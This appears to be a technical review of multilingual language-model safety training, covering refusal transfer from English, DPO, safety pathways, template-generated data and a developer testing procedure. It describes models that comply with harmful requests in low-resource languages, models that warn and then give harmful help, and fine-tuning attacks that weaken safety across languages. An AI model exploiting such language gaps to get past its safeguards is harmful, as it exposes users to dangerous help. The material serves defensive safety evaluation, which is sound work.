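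| It recognises the harm but doesn't refuse | It warns the user and then helps | Harmful and harmless requests are well separated |

Vij and colleagues give an extreme example of misunderstanding. One model was asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was a certain woman's biological parent. It replied with garbled Telugu about a film star, then switched to English and described where the American actress Reese Witherspoon lives. It would be pointless to call this reply safe or unsafe, and the reviewers added a "not applicable" label for such cases.

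The results for Bashkir and Tajik could come from misunderstanding or from a failure to recognise harm. Ivanova counts every reply that isn't a refusal as compliance, so a confused reply counts against the model as much as a dangerous one. In Belarusian, the model failed to refuse about 24% of harmful requests, but only 16% of its replies counted as successful attacks. The share of confused replies could be larger in Bashkir and Tajik, where the model is probably weaker. The requests were machine translations, which Ivanova checked using knowledge of related languages, not native fluency. The study didn't test whether the model understood the requests, so asking it to summarise them would help. Writing the Tajik requests in the Persian alphabet would also show whether unfamiliar spelling is part of the problem.

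When a model warns about harm and then gives harmful help anyway, this suggests that it recognised the harm but failed to withhold the help. Vij and colleagues saw this in Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, and in English replies about privacy. Anthropic describes something similar in Fable 5.1, which sometimes refused the explicit request and then gave related practical details. So this failure isn't specific to low-resource languages, and making a model better at recognising harm in Telugu would not necessarily fix it.

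When researchers can't see inside a model, refusal and over-refusal rates can still help to separate poor recognition from reluctance to refuse. Suppose the model in effect gives each request a harm score and refuses if the score is above a threshold. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between the two curves is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of harmful requests refused, F is the share of harmless requests refused, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A larger d′ means that the model tells the two kinds of request apart better, wherever it sets the threshold.

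In an invented example, a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 4% of harmless ones in English, which gives a d′ of 3.4. It refuses only 80% of harmful requests in Swahili and Yoruba. If it also refuses 0.5% of harmless requests in Swahili, d′ is again 3.4, so the model recognises harm as well as it does in English but needs a stronger signal before it refuses. If it refuses 20% of harmless requests in Yoruba, d′ is only 1.7, which means it is worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The method needs many harmless requests, because in a test with 200 of them, a rate of 0.5% is a single refusal, and one more would lower the Swahili d′ to about 3.2.

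Poor comprehension can also lower d′, so the comprehension check has to come first. The researcher can then calculate d′ using only the requests the model summarised correctly in both languages. Any remaining drop is better evidence that the model understands the words but fails to recognise the danger.

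## Choosing a safety training method when most data is in English

A developer with thousands of example refusals in English and hardly any in Slovenian can train on only the English ones, translate them, or try to train only the parts of the network that languages share. Training on English alone takes the least work, but its results should depend on which of the four possible answers about the model's world model is correct.

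| Possible answer | What English-only safety training should do |
|---|---|
| One shared model, translation at the edges | Improve refusals about equally in every language the model understands |
| A shared model that runs through English | Improve them wherever the model converts the request into English well |
| Several partly separate models | Improve them in English and hardly anywhere else |
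| Sharing that varies | Improve them most in the languages, and for the kinds of harm, that share most with English |

The third prediction looks the least likely, since languages share many concepts inside the model. But transfer requires more than a shared concept of harm, because training can still make refusal depend on something else.

### What English examples leave open

Developers often teach refusals with direct preference optimization (DPO). Each training example is a request with two replies, one to prefer and one to reject. If the request is for a poison recipe, the preferred reply is a refusal and the rejected one gives the recipe. Training compares the model with a copy of itself from before training, and minimises

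loss = −ln σ(β ln(a/b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here a is the preferred reply's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the copy, b is the same ratio for the rejected reply, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. At the start, a and b are both 1, and the loss is 0.69. If the refusal becomes three times as likely and the recipe half as likely, a/b is 6, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.61.

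No term in this formula represents harm. Training keeps any change that makes the refusals more likely and the recipes less likely, and if every example is in English, more than one change has this effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network has a harm signal, which is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and an English signal, which is 1 for English text and 0 for other text. The model could learn to refuse when the harm signal exceeds 0.5, or it could learn to refuse when the two signals add up to more than 1.5. Both rules handle every English request correctly, but a model that learned the second rule would help with a harmful request in Swahili, because the signals would add up to only 1.

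Examples of refusals in any language other than English, even French, can rule out the second rule, which more English data can't do. The model's refusals in Swahili might therefore improve without any Swahili examples. The first rule can also fail if the harm signal is much weaker in Swahili than in English, as it seems to be in some low-resource languages.

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024), in *mOthello*, show in a toy setting that a shared world model doesn't guarantee transfer. They trained small networks to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, with the games written in several artificial languages that used different symbols for the same moves. A probe trained to read the board from one language got only about half the squares right in another when the two had no symbols in common, but 97% when they had four in common.

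They then trained such a network further on a wider range of games in only one language. Its predictions improved in that language and got worse in the other, even though the two languages shared a representation of the board. Predictions improved in both languages only if the network had learned from the start to output moves in a common set of symbols, whatever the input language.

Othello is far simpler than natural language, but the result suggests that refusals might fail to transfer at the output, because Slovenian and English refusals use different words.

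### Preference training in one language or twelve

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* compares English-only training with several multilingual mixtures. Its dataset, RefusEU, contains harmful requests in 12 European languages, each with a refusal to prefer and a harmful reply to reject. The researchers started from versions of Llama with the refusal direction removed, so that refusals after training would come mainly from the new data. They tested the trained models on 1,400 other requests per language, covering the same 14 kinds of harm.

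The table shows the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer. The high-resource languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the others are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Training data | Examples | 70B model, high-resource | 70B model, others | 8B model, high-resource | 8B model, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 67.2 | 68.7 | 59.8 | 59.0 |
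| English | 2,889 | 1.2 | 9.1 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 0.6 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 6.0 |

Safety training in English alone cut the large model's harmful answers from 67.9% to 5.1%, averaged across all 12 languages, which rules out fully separate representations of harm. But the rate after training was still 19.8% in Slovenian, compared with 0.05% in English. A developer couldn't release a model in Slovenia with that rate, so the paper's conclusion that English alone is insufficient is right for this model.

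The mixture of all twelve languages had twelve times as many examples as the English set, so the amount of data could explain part of its advantage, but is unlikely to explain all of it. When trained on six times as many examples as the English set, with none in Slovenian, the large model still gave harmful answers to 11.1% of Slovenian requests, compared with 1.5% when trained on all twelve languages.

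The small model, by contrast, gave fewer harmful answers on average after English-only training (2.5%) than after training in all twelve languages (3.5%). When the researchers trained it on each language separately, English examples worked better for seven of the eleven other languages than examples in the language itself. Transfer from other languages to English was much weaker. After training on English, the model gave harmful answers to 6.2% of Latvian requests, but after training on Latvian, it gave harmful answers to 35% of English requests.

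After English-only training, the small model's share of replies in the language of the request fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, which weakens an otherwise strong case for this method. The large model kept replying in the right language. The small model may have learned to produce an English refusal whatever the input language, much like the Othello networks with one common set of output symbols. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B similarly almost always refuses with the same English sentence, and it gave harmful answers to at most 2% of the requests in each of the 12 languages. Such refusals prevent harmful answers, but a Slovak speaker who asks about suicide needs a reply in Slovak.

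Preference training hardly affected knowledge. On Global MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many languages, training in all twelve languages lowered the average score from 73.0% to 72.7% for the large model and from 52.4% to 52.0% for the small one. But a multiple-choice exam doesn't measure writing quality. On a separate set of everyday writing tasks, most versions of the large model made more language errors after preference training, especially in the lower-resource languages. Testing with harmful requests also doesn't measure how often a model refuses harmless ones.

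### Training the pathways that languages share

If a model uses some of the same components to refuse requests in different languages, a developer could train only those components. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that contribute strongly to refusals of harmful requests but not to ordinary replies. They then linked neurons in neighbouring layers if the two tended to be active together on harmful requests, or if changing the first also changed the second. They call these links safety pathways.

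Some pathways in Qwen3-8B appear in both English and another language. When researchers disabled these shared pathways, the share of harmful answers in languages other than English rose from 33% to 92% on the AdvBench-x test. Disabling the same number of random pathways changed almost nothing, so the shared pathways matter for refusals.

For training, Miao and colleagues translated harmful English requests and their refusals into other languages. The model learned to imitate the refusals, but only the parameters in the English safety pathways could change, which was 0.5% to 0.7% of the total. A short derivation in the paper shows why the translations matter. For a small training step, the change in the model's error on Swahili refusals is approximately

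ΔL ≈ −η(g_E · g_S + α g_S · g_S),

where η is the size of the step, α is the weight given to the Swahili examples, and g_E and g_S are the directions, within the shared pathways, in which the error on English and Swahili refusals rises fastest. The English examples help only as far as the two directions agree, and they do damage if the directions are opposed. The Swahili examples always help, because the product of a direction with itself can't be negative. Overlapping pathways are therefore not enough for transfer, as the paper itself concludes.

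The researchers tested this by leaving out the translations. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, averaged over several languages.

| Model and test | English examples only | English and other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, AdvBench-x | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, MultiJail | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | 5.9 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 23.4 | 8.3 |

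English examples produced most of the improvement for Gemma, since its rates before training were 3.8% on AdvBench-x and 12.3% on MultiJail. They did not improve Qwen's rate on MultiJail, which was 23.4% after English-only training. The paper lists Qwen's rates before training as 22.8% and 15.2% and appears to have swapped the two tests, but 23.4% is higher than both. English-only training can therefore carry over to other languages much better in one model than in another of similar size, even when the method is the same.

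Training in several languages also helped languages that were left out. When the researchers removed Bengali, Korean, Afrikaans, Hungarian or Nepali from Gemma's training data, one at a time, the average rate of harmful answers in the missing language still fell from 10.1% to 3.9% on MultiJail. We would expect this if examples in several languages stop the model from treating English as part of the reason to refuse.

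It is less clear that training only the pathways is better than ordinary training. Miao and colleagues compared it with LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed. The two were about equally good on Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B, and the pathway method was far ahead only on Qwen. The LoRA runs also used a higher learning rate and more passes through the data, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. Small differences mean little here because the paper reports two different MultiJail rates in Bengali for the same untrained Gemma, 20.3% in one table and 13.0% in another.

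The method preserved scores on mathematics and general knowledge. On XSTest, a set of harmless English requests that sound dangerous, refusals fell slightly for Gemma and Llama but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% for Qwen.

### Making the missing data from templates

Language models often refuse to translate harmful requests. The template method described earlier avoids this by leaving the dangerous words blank until after translation. Neuwinger and colleagues used it to turn 2,000 English requests into training data in 44 languages, with up to 15 harmful versions of each request per language and matching harmless versions.

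They trained four small models in two steps. In the first, each model learned to imitate refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones, along with general instruction data. In the second, each model was trained with DPO on pairs of replies it had written. The table shows percentages before training, after the first step and after both.

| Model | Harmful requests that got harmful help | Harmless requests refused | School mathematics correct |
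|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3, 3.0, 1.4 | 10.3, 13.4, 6.3 | 63.3, 50.3, 51.4 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3, 3.0, 1.3 | 23.2, 13.5, 6.0 | 80.2, 72.8, 72.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5, 4.3, 2.9 | 2.7, 28.4, 19.8 | 83.0, 75.6, 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9, 1.7, 2.0 | 4.5, 14.1, 5.3 | 84.0, 67.9, 68.5 |

All four models gave harmful help less often after training, and safety improved almost as much in languages absent from the training data as in those included. The preference step helped mainly by undoing much of the over-refusal that imitation had caused, though not in every model. Olmo ended up refusing a fifth of the harmless requests, seven times its original rate.

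All four models also lost between 7 and 16 points in mathematics. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the quality of the general instruction data caused the drop. If they are right, better general data would solve the problem without changing the safety examples. Training another copy on the general data alone would show whether they are right.

### Why toxicity training seemed to transfer better

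*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) appears to contradict the RefusEU result. Li, Yong and Bach used DPO on about 24,600 English pairs, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same text. They then gave the models toxic prompts in 17 languages and had them write 25 continuations of each. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT, a small multilingual model, and from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3 8B.

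In mGPT, Li and colleagues traced the effect to 36 neurons out of 196,608. These neurons were active on toxic prompts in many languages, and several promoted related words in many languages at once, such as sexual terms in English, Spanish and Russian. English training made the neurons less active in every language. Turning them down directly, without any training, also reduced toxicity in all 17 languages.

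That suggests one reason why toxicity and refusal might differ. To become less toxic, a model only has to stop doing something, and if the same neurons promote insults in every language, reducing their activity in English also reduces it in Korean. To refuse a request, the model has to detect a harmful purpose, even when the wording is polite, and then produce a different kind of reply in the user's language. Refusal therefore has more steps that can fail in one language but not in another.

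The two results are also more alike than their conclusions suggest. English-only training reduced harmful answers by 92% in the large RefusEU model, the same proportion as toxicity in mGPT and more than the 69% for Llama 3. The measures differ, but part of the disagreement is clearly about standards. A rate of 20% after training counts as a success for toxicity in Llama 3 but as a failure for refusals in Slovenian. No experiment here trains one model on both tasks with the same languages and amount of data, so we can't tell how much of the difference is real.

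Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, confirmed that DPO in English lowers toxicity in other languages, but Llama 3.1 then wrote in the wrong language more often and two Aya models became less fluent. Training the models to imitate non-toxic English text, without rejected examples, made them more toxic. The researchers recommend training in the target language, particularly if little text is available in it.

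Neplenbroek and colleagues also tried to predict where transfer would work. Li and colleagues had found that toxicity fell most in the languages whose sentences mGPT could best match with their English translations (a correlation of 0.73), but this pattern appeared in only some of the models Neplenbroek and colleagues tested. The amount of web text in a language was a better predictor, though only a moderate one, and it failed for the Aya models.

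### Unwanted behaviour spreads too

If good behaviour carries over from English, bad behaviour might too. *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (2024) reports that training on harmful examples in one language can disrupt safety in all languages, and attributes this to safety parameters that the languages share. The starting models for the RefusEU experiments are consistent with this. The large one, with its refusal direction removed, gave harmful answers to at least half of the requests in 11 of the 12 languages and to 49.8% in German.

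Political opinions trained in English also spread to other languages. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) used DPO on statements from English-language party manifestos to push two small models left or right. The models' opinions shifted by almost the same amount in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. A developer who unintentionally trains a political slant into a model's English answers should therefore expect to find it in the German ones. All five languages have plenty of training text, so the result may not extend to languages with little, such as Swahili.

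Harmless data can also cause damage, though much less uniformly. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) trained six small models on 1,000 ordinary questions and answers, in English or one of eight translations, and checked the data for anything related to safety. Training Gemma-3-4B on the English version hardly changed how often it complied with harmful requests in English. Training it on the Portuguese version made it comply with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese. Training in languages other than English generally made it comply with fewer harmful requests in English.

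Anyone who tested that Portuguese model only in English would probably have thought it had become safer. Changes in general ability didn't reliably predict the changes in safety either. Models often complied less in other languages to begin with, so some of the increase in compliance may reflect better Portuguese, but users get the harmful answers either way.

### A procedure for a developer

Developers should run the tests before any new training to provide a baseline. They should start with the languages that have the most users and, among the languages they intend to support, those with the least training text. Testing one language is a poor substitute for testing a related one. After English-only training, the large RefusEU model gave harmful answers to 3.2% of requests in Czech and 13.5% in Slovak, although speakers of the two languages can largely understand each other.

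No developer can test hundreds of languages thoroughly, so it helps to test a random sample of the languages that would otherwise be left out. Developers can then estimate what share of the untested languages would fail. Even if ten randomly chosen languages all pass, up to about a quarter of the others could still fail (at 95% confidence).

In each language, the developer needs harmful requests, matched harmless ones, and a check that the model understands both. Native speakers should review the requests and a sample of the grades. If the model reasons before it answers, the tests should cover the languages it is likely to reason in, since the reasoning language can change its judgements.

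The developer then trains on the English data and repeats the tests. Relying on transfer is justified if the rate of harmful help stays below a limit set in advance in every tested language, not just on average. The limit determines how many requests the test needs. If none of n independent requests gets harmful help, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so showing that a language's rate is below 1% takes at least 300 requests with no failures. Thirty requests in ten wordings each would be much weaker evidence.

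| Result after English-only training | What to do next |
|---|---|
| Every tested language is below the limit, and replies are in the right language | Rely on transfer, and keep testing more languages |
| Harmful help is above the limit in a language the model understands | Add refusals and matched harmless requests in that language |
| The model often misunderstands requests in a language | Improve its ability in that language before judging its refusals |
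| It refuses, but in English | Add refusals in the user's language, then test harmful requests again |
| Harmful help is also above the limit in English | Correct the English training first |

A developer who needs to add data should include several languages at once, keep the English examples, and leave out a few languages to test transfer. If the omitted languages improve as much as the others, the model has probably learned something general, and data in every language may be unnecessary. If they don't, the developer should add them to the training data and leave out different languages for the next test, since transfer can only be tested on languages the new data didn't include. Ordinary preference training on this mixture is the sensible starting point, because training only the shared pathways takes extra analysis and has so far shown a clear advantage on only one model.

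To check for over-refusal, the developer compares the refusal rate on harmless requests before and after training, separately for each language. If the rate rises, more harmless examples or a preference step on the model's own replies may lower it. Checking for lost ability takes several tests, because Global MMLU scores barely moved in the RefusEU experiments while writing got worse, and mathematics suffered most in the template experiments. To see whether the safety examples caused a loss, the developer can compare the model with a copy trained on the same general data without them. If both lose the same 12 points in mathematics, removing the safety examples won't recover those points.

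All of these tests need repeating after any later training, even when a customer does that training on harmless data. Hawkins and colleagues changed how their models handled harmful requests by training them on only 1,000 ordinary examples, so a company that adapts a model for Portuguese customer service should retest the model's refusals in both Portuguese and English.
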